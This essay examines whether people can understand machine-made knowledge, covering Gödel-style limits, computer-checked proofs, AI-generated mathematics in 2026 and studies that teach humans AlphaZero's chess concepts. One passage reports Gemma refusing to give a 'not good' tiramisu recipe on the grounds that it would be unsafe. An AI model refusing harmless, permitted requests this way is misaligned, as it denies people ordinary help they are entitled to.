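The computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth asks whether people could fully understand themselves. In 1951, Gödel suggested that either no program can accurately simulate the human mind, or there is a particular truth of arithmetic that the human mind cannot master. Gödel's argument assumed that people reason by fixed rules and never contradict themselves. In standard logic, anyone who accepts a contradiction can deduce every statement, including 0 = 1, so even one human mistake undermines the argument.

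The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have used Gödel's work to argue that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer could. But Aaronson points out that humans make mistakes, as the logician Gottlob Frege did about the consistency of his own system, and that a computer may be allowed to make them too.

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, presents a theorem that does not require anyone to be infallible or even consistent. (An earlier result, the Comprehensibility Theorem, which Charlesworth (2014) explained for AI researchers, did require some correctness.) He treats a person simply as a function that takes questions and gives answers, each of which a finite number of bits can encode. Only the first answer to each question counts, and the person gets no outside help. He proves that at least one of the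 following is true of any such person:

- No Turing machine can accurately reproduce the person's answers.
- There is a particular program such that the person cannot correctly say whether it ever stops.

To see why, suppose a program accurately reproduces Ann's answers. We can use it to build another program, D, which asks the simulated Ann whether D will ever stop. If she says yes, D runs forever. If she says no, D stops. If she never answers, D waits forever. The real Ann gives the same answer as the simulation, so she will either be wrong or never answer.

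Charlesworth combines this theorem with a demanding standard from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. If no program can reproduce Ann's answers, nobody can fully understand her by Knuth's standard. If some program can, she has a blind spot about a variant of that program. The Church-Turing thesis implies that no advance in programming languages would remove this limitation. The limitation also applies to any finite team of people. Even if they had an AI system that accurately simulated the whole team, they could not completely master how it worked.

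The theorem follows straightforwardly from Turing's work, but it shows little about understanding. Ann may fully understand D, including why her first answer is bound to fail. Once she has said no, she can work out that D stops, and a friend who hears her answer can say so too. Charlesworth notes that Ann might accept the true statement if someone showed it to her without the opposite statement beside it. He also notes that his theorem holds for a rock, which has a blind spot because it never answers. Knuth's standard is too strict, because physicists understand a great deal about turbulence that they cannot simulate accurately.

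### Wolpert and the unimaginable

Wolpert worries more about things that people cannot even conceive of than about limits like Gödel's, because those limits apply to questions that people can at least ask. A paramecium, which is a single-celled organism, cannot understand human questions about the universe, or even what a question is. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality might require something as far beyond questions as questions are beyond anything a paramecium has.

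He also discusses oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no Turing machine can, such as whether any given program will ever stop. A computer with an oracle for that question still could not always determine whether computers with the same oracle will stop. That would take a stronger oracle, and so on without end. If the universe contained such devices, the first premise of Deutsch's argument would be false.

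Even then, people could understand a great deal about them. Nobody can compute all of an oracle's answers, but a student can learn in an afternoon what the oracle does and why no program could replace it. Deutsch likewise says that physicists could study a law of nature that no computer could evaluate. So people can understand a function without being able to compute it. This is the reverse of Searle's room, where the man computes a function he doesn't understand.

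Oracles therefore give little support to Wolpert's main worry, which is about missing concepts. The paramecium illustrates it better, but the gap between a paramecium and a person includes all of thought and language, and nobody can say what a similar gap above us would contain. According to a Santa Fe Institute summary, Wolpert ended a version of his essay for *Aeon* magazine with two possible ways out, contact with alien intelligence and a "hyper-computer" that could explore what its makers cannot comprehend. Either might produce answers that people could never have reached alone. But if people lacked the concepts in those answers and could not learn them, they could only pass the answers on without understanding them, as Searle does with the slips of paper in his room.

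## Proofs that can be checked but not understood

Mathematicians have had to accept proofs they could not fully follow. The first famous case was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer, which did more checking than any person could repeat by hand.

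Appel and Haken's strategy for proving the four-colour theorem is easy to follow. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. It cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could shrink that country to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so one is left for it. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument of this kind rules it out. Appel and Haken listed 1,936 arrangements and showed that a smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours confirming that every arrangement on the list is reducible, so no map needs five colours.

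In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a proof at all. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through it and see that it was right, but nobody could survey the computer's part. He argued that mathematicians who accepted it were relying on a kind of experiment and had changed what they meant by "proof". He imagined Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, starts to announce results by saying that the proof is too long to write down but that he has checked it. The Martians trust him, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

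Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability only lets people check a proof, and that a chain of valid steps proves its conclusion whether or not anyone can read it. This seems right about what makes a proof valid, but people also read proofs to find out why a theorem is true. In 1996, four mathematicians cut the list of arrangements to 633, still too many to check comfortably by hand. Few mathematicians now doubt the theorem. They understand why it follows if every arrangement is reducible, but the only reason anyone can give for why every arrangement is reducible is that the computer tried them all.

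### A proof of 200 terabytes

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a far longer proof. A Pythagorean triple is a set of whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They asked whether one could colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825.

A smaller problem shows how such a proof works. We try to colour the numbers from 1 to 5 so that a, b and c never all have the same colour when a + b = c, where a and b may be equal.

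1. Make 1 red. (Starting with blue would only swap the colours.)
2. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 has to be blue.
3. Since 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 has to be red.
4. Since 1 + 3 = 4, the number 3 has to be blue.
5. Since 1 + 4 = 5, the number 5 cannot be red, and since 2 + 3 = 5, it cannot be blue.

A colouring in the Pythagorean problem can reach a dead end in the same way. The number 7,825 forms one triple with 625 and 7,800, and another with 5,180 and 5,865. If the first pair is red and the second is blue, there is no colour left for 7,825. But the choices are rarely forced for long, so the program guesses a colour, follows the consequences, and then goes back and tries the other. It covered all 2^7825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits, by splitting the problem into about a million cases.

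The record of this work fills about 200 terabytes. One person reading at ordinary speed, roughly 25 bytes a second, would need some 250,000 years to read it. Yu and Jia (2025) report in *Truth Without Comprehension* that a computing cluster can check it in about two days.

The record could contain an idea that nobody has noticed, or it could just be long. The fairly short program that generated it does not show why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at 10,000.

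The problem about sums suggests an answer. In 1916, Issai Schur proved that with any finite number of colours, the colouring must eventually fail. A short proof uses a row of numbered dots, with every two dots joined by a line in the colour of the difference between their numbers. Frank Ramsey proved that, with enough dots, some three of them must be joined by lines of a single colour. If their numbers are i, j and k, in increasing order, then j − i, k − j and k − i all have that colour, and the first two add up to the third.

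That explains why the colouring has to fail, but not exactly where. With five colours, it is possible up to 160 and no further, and according to Yu and Jia the proof takes up 2 petabytes, ten times as much as the proof about triples. Somebody may likewise find a short explanation of why no colouring of the triples can go on forever, even if there is no short explanation for the number 7,825.

### Certainty without insight

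Formal verification lets people trust a proof they cannot read. Someone writes the proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. For example, the kernel accepts B if the proof has already established A and "if A then B". It only compares the shapes of the formulas, as Searle does with his slips of paper, so it can check a proof about prime numbers without representing what a prime number is. The kernel is short enough for experts to examine closely, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof.

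Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The conjecture states that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. After years of work, his referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct. Hales then led a project called Flyspeck to formalise the proof so that a computer could check it. According to Yu and Jia, an argument of a few hundred pages became half a million lines of code, which the proof checker's kernel expanded into hundreds of millions of steps. A mathematician who read 1,000 steps an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need two centuries to read 400 million steps.

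Those figures make the proof seem harder to understand than it is, because formalising any proof makes it much longer. Mathematicians can study the shorter, informal version of Hales's argument and let a computer check the individual steps.

Yu and Jia also worry that the checkers themselves could be wrong. A bug in the proof assistant Coq once let it certify false theorems, and in 1994 a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip caused errors in division. Perfect certainty is therefore impossible, but proof checkers have a much better record than human referees, and several kernels written by different people and running on different hardware are unlikely to make the same mistake.

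Mathematicians usually don't write proofs that a machine can check. Aaronson observes in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* that when they call a theorem "proved", they mean they have agreed that somebody could write such a proof, if anyone were willing to do the tedious coding. Their mistakes are often harmless because they understand the plan of the proof. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians were able to correct because the plan was robust. If nobody understands the plan of a machine's proof, nobody can repair it, so the proof depends much more on the formal check.

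Yu and Jia propose that every proof should come with versions short enough for each reader. These would replace the omitted steps with cryptographic hashes, codes that change if anyone alters the text they stand for. The hashes would assure readers that nobody had tampered with the omitted steps, but wouldn't help them see why those steps work. Yu and Jia concede that some proofs may have no version that is both short enough and faithful.

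### How a weak checker can test a stronger mind

One can even check a claim without a written proof. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited abilities questions a prover who may be far more powerful. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published the classic example in 1986. It concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other.

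If two graphs do have the same structure, the prover can show this by giving the right renaming. It is harder to show that they differ. Two graphs with 100 dots each have about 10^158 possible renamings, and nobody knows a short certificate that would always rule them all out. But the checker can do the following:

1. She tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its dots at random and shows the prover the result.
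3. The prover has to say which graph she started from.

If the graphs differ in structure, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so even an infinitely powerful prover can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing right in all 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

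After 20 correct answers, the checker can be almost certain that the graphs differ without having any idea how they differ. She has better grounds for confidence than Tymoczko's Martians, who trust Simon because of his record. Her confidence comes from a short argument about coin tosses that she understands completely.

In 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by Lance Fortnow and others, showed that a checker can use this method for any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. One such problem is who would win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. An alien could therefore convince people of many things that it could never explain to them. But the checker has to understand the question and state it exactly, and a dog couldn't do that with a question about calculus.

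### Viazovska's theorem and Bessis's forecast

In 2016, Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, and with four colleagues she solved the problem in 24 dimensions. She won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2022. Early in 2026, the company Math Inc used AI to formalise both results in about 200,000 lines of Lean, which angered many of the people who had been formalising her work by hand.

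The mathematician David Bessis explains why in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Lean users share a library called Mathlib, whose definitions and theorems are general enough for others to build on. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, calls the work of turning a one-off formalisation into library mathematics "canonization". It often means changing the definitions or even the theorem. Math Inc had not done this work, and after its announcement nobody else would get much credit for doing it.

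Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer, like Mathlib, and a layer he calls "Mathslop", which will contain results "known to be correct via proofs that no human has ever understood". He argues that such proofs add nothing to mathematics, because its purpose is to improve how people think.

Viazovska's theorem is an odd example of this, since mathematicians understood her own proof years before Math Inc produced its code. The example shows only that formalising a clear proof can produce code nobody wants to read. Bessis overstates his case when he calls unintelligible mathematics "literally meaningless", because people can understand a theorem, and use it to prove others, without understanding its proof. But he accepts that a library of such results might be valuable, and that machines may eventually learn to do the canonization too.

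Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is more cheerful. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he imagines a library, written by superintelligent AIs, that contains every possible proof. Litt thinks mathematicians would be delighted, even though they could add nothing new to it, and would get straight to work because their job is to understand things.

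A library of every proof would be hard to use, however. Any theorem has endless correct proofs, most of them full of pointless steps, so readers would need help to find one they could learn from. Without that help, they could face something like the output of First Proof, a test in which mathematicians gave AI systems 10 small problems from their own unpublished research. The systems solved perhaps eight, but they also wrote thousands of pages of what Litt calls "garbage", with errors buried in tedious calculations.

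### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a small part of Litt's library, 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

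Some of the statements are easy to understand. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a claim that five colours are not enough to colour every point of a plane so that points exactly one unit apart have different colours.

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who dismissed some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But the quality varies. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic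 University of Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at had better citations of other people's work.

These are complaints about the writing, made by a few experts within days of the release. None of these mathematicians claimed to have found an idea that people could not learn. The Free Press Journal also reports that people edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function, one of the most important results, to make it more readable. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents an earlier set of results, people worked with the model on the manuscripts before it formalised the arguments. Editing would not help much if people could not understand the ideas.

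It is also unclear how many of the results are correct. About 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said about half of the results had appeared without full verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told reporters he expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors.

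Even with a formal proof, people still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians wanted, because the kernel cannot. On 10 October, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed this for the new results.

### What the machine actually proved

This problem had already come up with the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Millennium problem, and published a paper with a formal proof. Mint reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

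Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the formal proof does not match the paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who work through the paper are studying an argument that no computer has checked, and almost nobody reads the code that contains the checked proof.

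The next announcement came on 26 October, when OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory exists, meaning that its equations have a sound mathematical basis. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and proving that it exists is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The written proof has 1,147 pages and the formal one has about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November, though its members said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

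The committee could do this because it concentrated on what the formal proof established. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the proof establishes the theorem OpenAI announced. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the model had constructed Yang-Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

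In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit calls the 1,147 pages "slop" and denies that they solve half of the prize problem. He and the committee agree that the code runs but disagree about what it proves, and people can only settle the disagreement by understanding the definitions.

### What understanding a proof requires

David Ruelle's *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics* (2022) connects understanding a proof with the limits of working memory. People follow a proof by taking a few small pieces from earlier in the text and seeing that they fit together according to the rules. To keep the pieces small, mathematicians give short names to important structures. For example, the rotations of a square form a "group", because any two combine to make another and each can be undone. Once readers know the word, a single sentence about groups can replace a page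 about squares. Ruelle notes that such structures are generally not visible in the axioms.

He adds that someone may check a long computer proof step by step without understanding it as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with his account of fitting small pieces together, which he admits a computer could do almost as well. Understanding probably depends on the named structures, because they let a reader see what the steps are for. Bessis quotes Litt as saying that in the solutions to the First Proof problems, human authors often introduced useful new objects and terms, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead".

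A proof that nobody understands may be one that people could understand but have not yet digested. The Yang-Mills proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He may be wrong, but he evidently thinks the proof required more labour than people had put in, rather than ideas they could not have had.

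Working through a machine's proof can also reveal further results. According to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, a Ukrainian report of a *New Scientist* story, researchers who studied one of OpenAI's published proofs in late 2026 found that it also solved a harder problem, about how large certain electronic circuits must be. OpenAI had not given the model this problem. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University was one of the people who noticed the result.

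Some proofs, on the other hand, must be too long for anyone to digest. Ruelle traces this to Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a formula gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any theorem, based on the length of the theorem. A computer could then find out whether there was a proof that a given program stops by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Any program that stops has such a proof, which lists its steps, so the computer could tell which programs stop. Since that is impossible, there is no such formula. Some theorems that fit on a page therefore have no proof from the current axioms that would fit in all the world's libraries. Adding new axioms can make some proofs dramatically shorter, as Gödel's speed-up theorem shows.

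That argument doesn't identify any particular theorem that people care about. To show that nobody could ever digest a proof of the four-colour theorem, a mathematician would have to rule out every short proof, including proofs that use ideas nobody has had yet. The theorem is a good candidate, because fifty years have passed without a proof that people can check by hand. But other theorems went unproved for centuries before someone found a readable proof, as Fermat's last theorem did for more than 350 years.

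## Whether people can learn what AI systems have discovered

If people are to AI systems as dogs are to people, we could not learn a machine's best ideas however well we were taught. Researchers can test this in fields where machines already outperform human experts. Chess suits such a test because computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, and researchers can use a strong program to check whether a player has found the right move.

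In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. A program may outplay people because it calculates more, because it reasons in a new way about familiar ideas, or because it has ideas that people lack. Grandmasters can't learn to calculate as much as a computer, so the researchers looked for the other two advantages.

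### How to find a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The search selects one line of play and rejects many others. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains this choice and corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. This direction is a set of weights, one for each artificial neuron, that should make the weighted sum of the neurons' activity higher along the selected line than along a rejected one.

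Suppose there were only three neurons, with these levels of activity:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, first move | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Rejected line, first move | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Preferred line, second move | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Rejected line, second move | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Only neuron 2 is more active in the preferred line at both moves, so a simple direction gives it all the weight and ignores the others. Schut and colleagues concentrated on a layer with 16,384 neurons. They searched for weights with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

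Many directions found this way are uninteresting, either because they fit only one position or because they represent concepts people already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had reported many human concepts in the network, even though it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether each concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20 per cent of the time in positions where the concept mattered. They trained this student on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

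The second filter tested for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the layer with 16,384 neurons, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first filter. Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates passed both filters.

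A concept that passes the novelty filter may not be new to humans. The filter shows that positions from human games do not bring out the concept well in AlphaZero's network, but a grandmaster might still know the idea and rarely get to use it. The teachability results are more striking. After 50 rounds of training on a few well-chosen positions, the student network reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play, so these concepts were far easier to learn than to discover, at least for a network.

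### The four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have been world champions in some form of chess. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage had four puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues do not reveal which score belongs to which player.

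| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it, and the fourth player's one extra puzzle could easily be luck. No comparison group of grandmasters took the second test without the lesson, so the improvement may have come from easier puzzles, or from players learning to distrust the natural move after seeing a dozen strange solutions. However, the marking was strict. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final test but chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

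The comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one puzzle, the natural move brings a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, provokes Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the good square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster had chosen the natural move but, after seeing AlphaZero's line, called the detour clever and explained that the advanced pawn would give White something to attack. That player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two out of four afterwards.

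Another lesson, on gaining space on the board even if it means losing material, failed. Before the lesson, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle, though not all the ideas behind it. Afterwards, the grandmaster missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle, having considered it but rejected it because of a reply meant to keep Black's extra material. AlphaZero calculated further and found that this reply left a rook badly placed. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult and take more examples to teach.

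Because of the teachability filter, the grandmasters saw only concepts that a network had already learned from examples. Many of the rejected candidates may not have been concepts at all, but the filter would also have removed any real concept that no learner could pick up from examples. So the study is evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered, but it leaves open whether they could learn all of it. The filter may also have let through concepts that are unusually hard for people, because the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same kind of network.

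### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples because the concepts had no names. In the journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues describe one concept only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label would oversimplify it.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should invent words for the concepts AI systems learn. A familiar word can mislead. For example, when researchers found a part of a language model that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, they called it a "sentiment neuron", which made it easy to assume that it tracked what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind people to find out how the model's concept differs from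 theirs.

Their method adds a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents every word as a list of numbers, and training changes only the list for the new word, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. Each training example is a request that contains the word, with a better and a worse answer.

They tried this with Gemma, a language model from Google. Two of the three experiments taught a human concept to the model:

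- The first new word meant keeping to a required length. When they asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words in ordinary English, Gemma never complied in their test. With the new word, it complied much more often.
- The second meant giving varied answers. They asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, over and over. Random guessing would find the right number within 10 tries 69 per cent of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its chance was only about 20 per cent. The new word raised it substantially.

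The third experiment went in the other direction, from machine to human. Gemma scored its own answers, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones to stand for whatever Gemma rates as good. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma gave an effusive one. Asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused on the grounds that it could not provide unsafe recipes. Over 50 answers of each kind, Gemma gave the "good" answers an average score of 3.8 and the "not good" answers 3.2.

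This shows that Gemma tends to give refusals lower scores. But people could describe that tendency in ordinary English, and none of the three experiments tested whether anyone had learned a new concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that having a word for something does not mean understanding it.

They also concede a point that counts against hard limits. In reply to the objection that existing words are enough, they say that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, but that the description might be long and cumbersome. Someone who had to describe a house every time, instead of using the word, would never get as far as "houseboat". If length is the only problem, the new words do the same job as "group" in mathematics, and the limit they remove is a soft one.

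### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from far more people. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. Hewitt and colleagues write that nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to simulate 58 billion game patterns and judge how each move affected the chance of winning. Scientific American reports that the quality of human play stayed much the same for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also started to depart from known games earlier in a match. Before AlphaGo, new moves had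 on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones.

Professionals can raise their scores by memorising a program's favourite openings, so better moves don't prove better understanding. Shin and colleagues conclude only that AI may have improved human play by encouraging people to try moves that nobody had made before. A second study, described in University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, covered nearly 750,000 moves and found that professionals made better decisions when they used strategies a program had suggested. Neither study includes an equivalent of the grandmasters' comments. Still, professionals had played Go full-time for decades without getting measurably better and then improved within a few years, which is hard to explain if people could learn nothing from the machines.

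### Detectors designed by machine

In physics, people have explained some machine discoveries in detail. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program called Urania to design detectors for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as black hole collisions. The existing LIGO detectors send laser light down two arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the arms' lengths very slightly, which alters the light that comes back.

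Urania starts with a grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the program can turn one grid into a huge number of different detectors by adjusting the mirrors. Even a three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers. The program improved many versions at once and removed parts that made no difference. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found about 50 designs that were more sensitive than Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO, within the range of frequencies each was meant for. Krenn and colleagues had first used a computer to tune more than 50 of Voyager's settings, so the new designs' advantage came from their layout.

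Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs:

- The first is an all-purpose detector. It uses two lasers that feed the arms from the side, where LIGO has one laser whose light is split between them. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, a mirror over one of the two exits makes the laser light cancel at the other exit while the signals from the arms add up. This is interference, as with the electrons at two slits.
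- The second is for exploding stars. Its light bounces between mirrors that weigh only 10 grams and pushes them about, and the moving mirrors act on the light like a spring. To see what this contributes, the physicists simulated mirrors of infinite mass, which light cannot move. With the light mirrors, the signal was about a thousand times stronger and the noise only slightly greater.
- The third is for the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars, and they call it the least intuitive of the three. To get a layout simple enough to present, they accepted half the sensitivity of the machine's original.

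The physicists understand the second design well, because they can say what would happen if the mirrors were heavier. They understand the third less fully, because they can explain the simplified version, but half of the original's sensitivity depended on details they removed.

The researchers put all the designs in a public "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo" for others to study. The Debrief reports that analysis showed much of what Urania found relies on known processes, but that some of the designs suggest applications scientists do not yet fully understand. This does not show that nobody could understand them, since every part is familiar, such as a laser or a mirror, and a simulator built on known physics predicts how the whole will behave. People may still lack a short account of why a particular arrangement works so well.

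Better presentation can help people learn what AI systems have discovered. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) describes a newer system, from a team that includes Krenn and Sören Arlt, that designs quantum experiments and presents them in a form researchers can follow. According to the university, researchers had struggled with the unconventional designs that earlier systems produced, and the new approach helps them understand faster and better. If so, at least part of the earlier difficulty came from how the designs were presented.

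### The alien space of science

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) looks for ideas that people are unlikely to have but can follow once somebody states them. It calls an idea coherent if its parts could plausibly belong together in one piece of research, and available if researchers in the field are well placed to think of it. The "alien space" contains ideas that are coherent but not available.

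They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a particular training technique. One model learned which blocks tend to appear in the same paper. Another compared each combination of blocks with the past work of 39,791 authors, to estimate whether any group of them was likely to come up with it. Artiles and colleagues then ranked all 3,353,896 combinations of three blocks by

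F = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

where both quantities are measured relative to the average combination. They set β to 0.7. An idea with a coherence of 2 and an unavailability of 0 would then score 0.6, and one with 1 for each would score 1.0, so the less obvious idea would win. A language model turned the top 300 combinations into short research proposals.

To test whether such scores identify real research, they trained the models only on papers from before 2025 and checked the predictions against papers from that year. With β at 0, the top 10,000 combinations out of 1,143,135 included 762 of the 2,424 that appeared in 2025; a random selection would have included about 21. Only 29 of the 762 were completely new. Raising β to 0.4 reduced the total to 453 but raised the number of completely new ones to 40. At 0.9, the list contained none of the 2025 combinations. A paper on making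 language models run faster, which reviewers had praised for its novelty, rose from 1,489th place to first as β increased.

Ten people with postgraduate degrees also rated 10 proposals from each of several methods. The alien ideas averaged 4.03, about the same as ideas from the language model Claude, while random combinations averaged 3.75. With so few proposals, these differences mean little. The raters could at least follow the alien ideas well enough to judge how feasible and promising they were.

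That is not surprising, because Artiles and colleagues built the ideas entirely from concepts in published papers, and they say their system cannot produce new concepts. Pierucci and colleagues, who are interested in concepts that people could never acquire, point out that human investigators can still access the content of an alien hypothesis once somebody has formulated it. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) makes the same distinction between a "cultural alien", whose ideas are unfamiliar but understandable, and a "cognitive" alien, whose predictions no human scientist could understand. It describes an AI of the first kind that generated hypotheses by combining experience and literature in ways no current scientist could, but only suggests that people might build one of the second kind.

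### Hard to discover or impossible to grasp

The machines in these studies succeeded in large part by searching. With 10 optical parts, there are more than 100 million possible layouts for a detector, and no physicist has time to try them all. An idea that people lack the time to find can still be easy to explain to someone who knows what mirrors and lasers do. Mysterians can accept all this, because they claim that people lack certain concepts.

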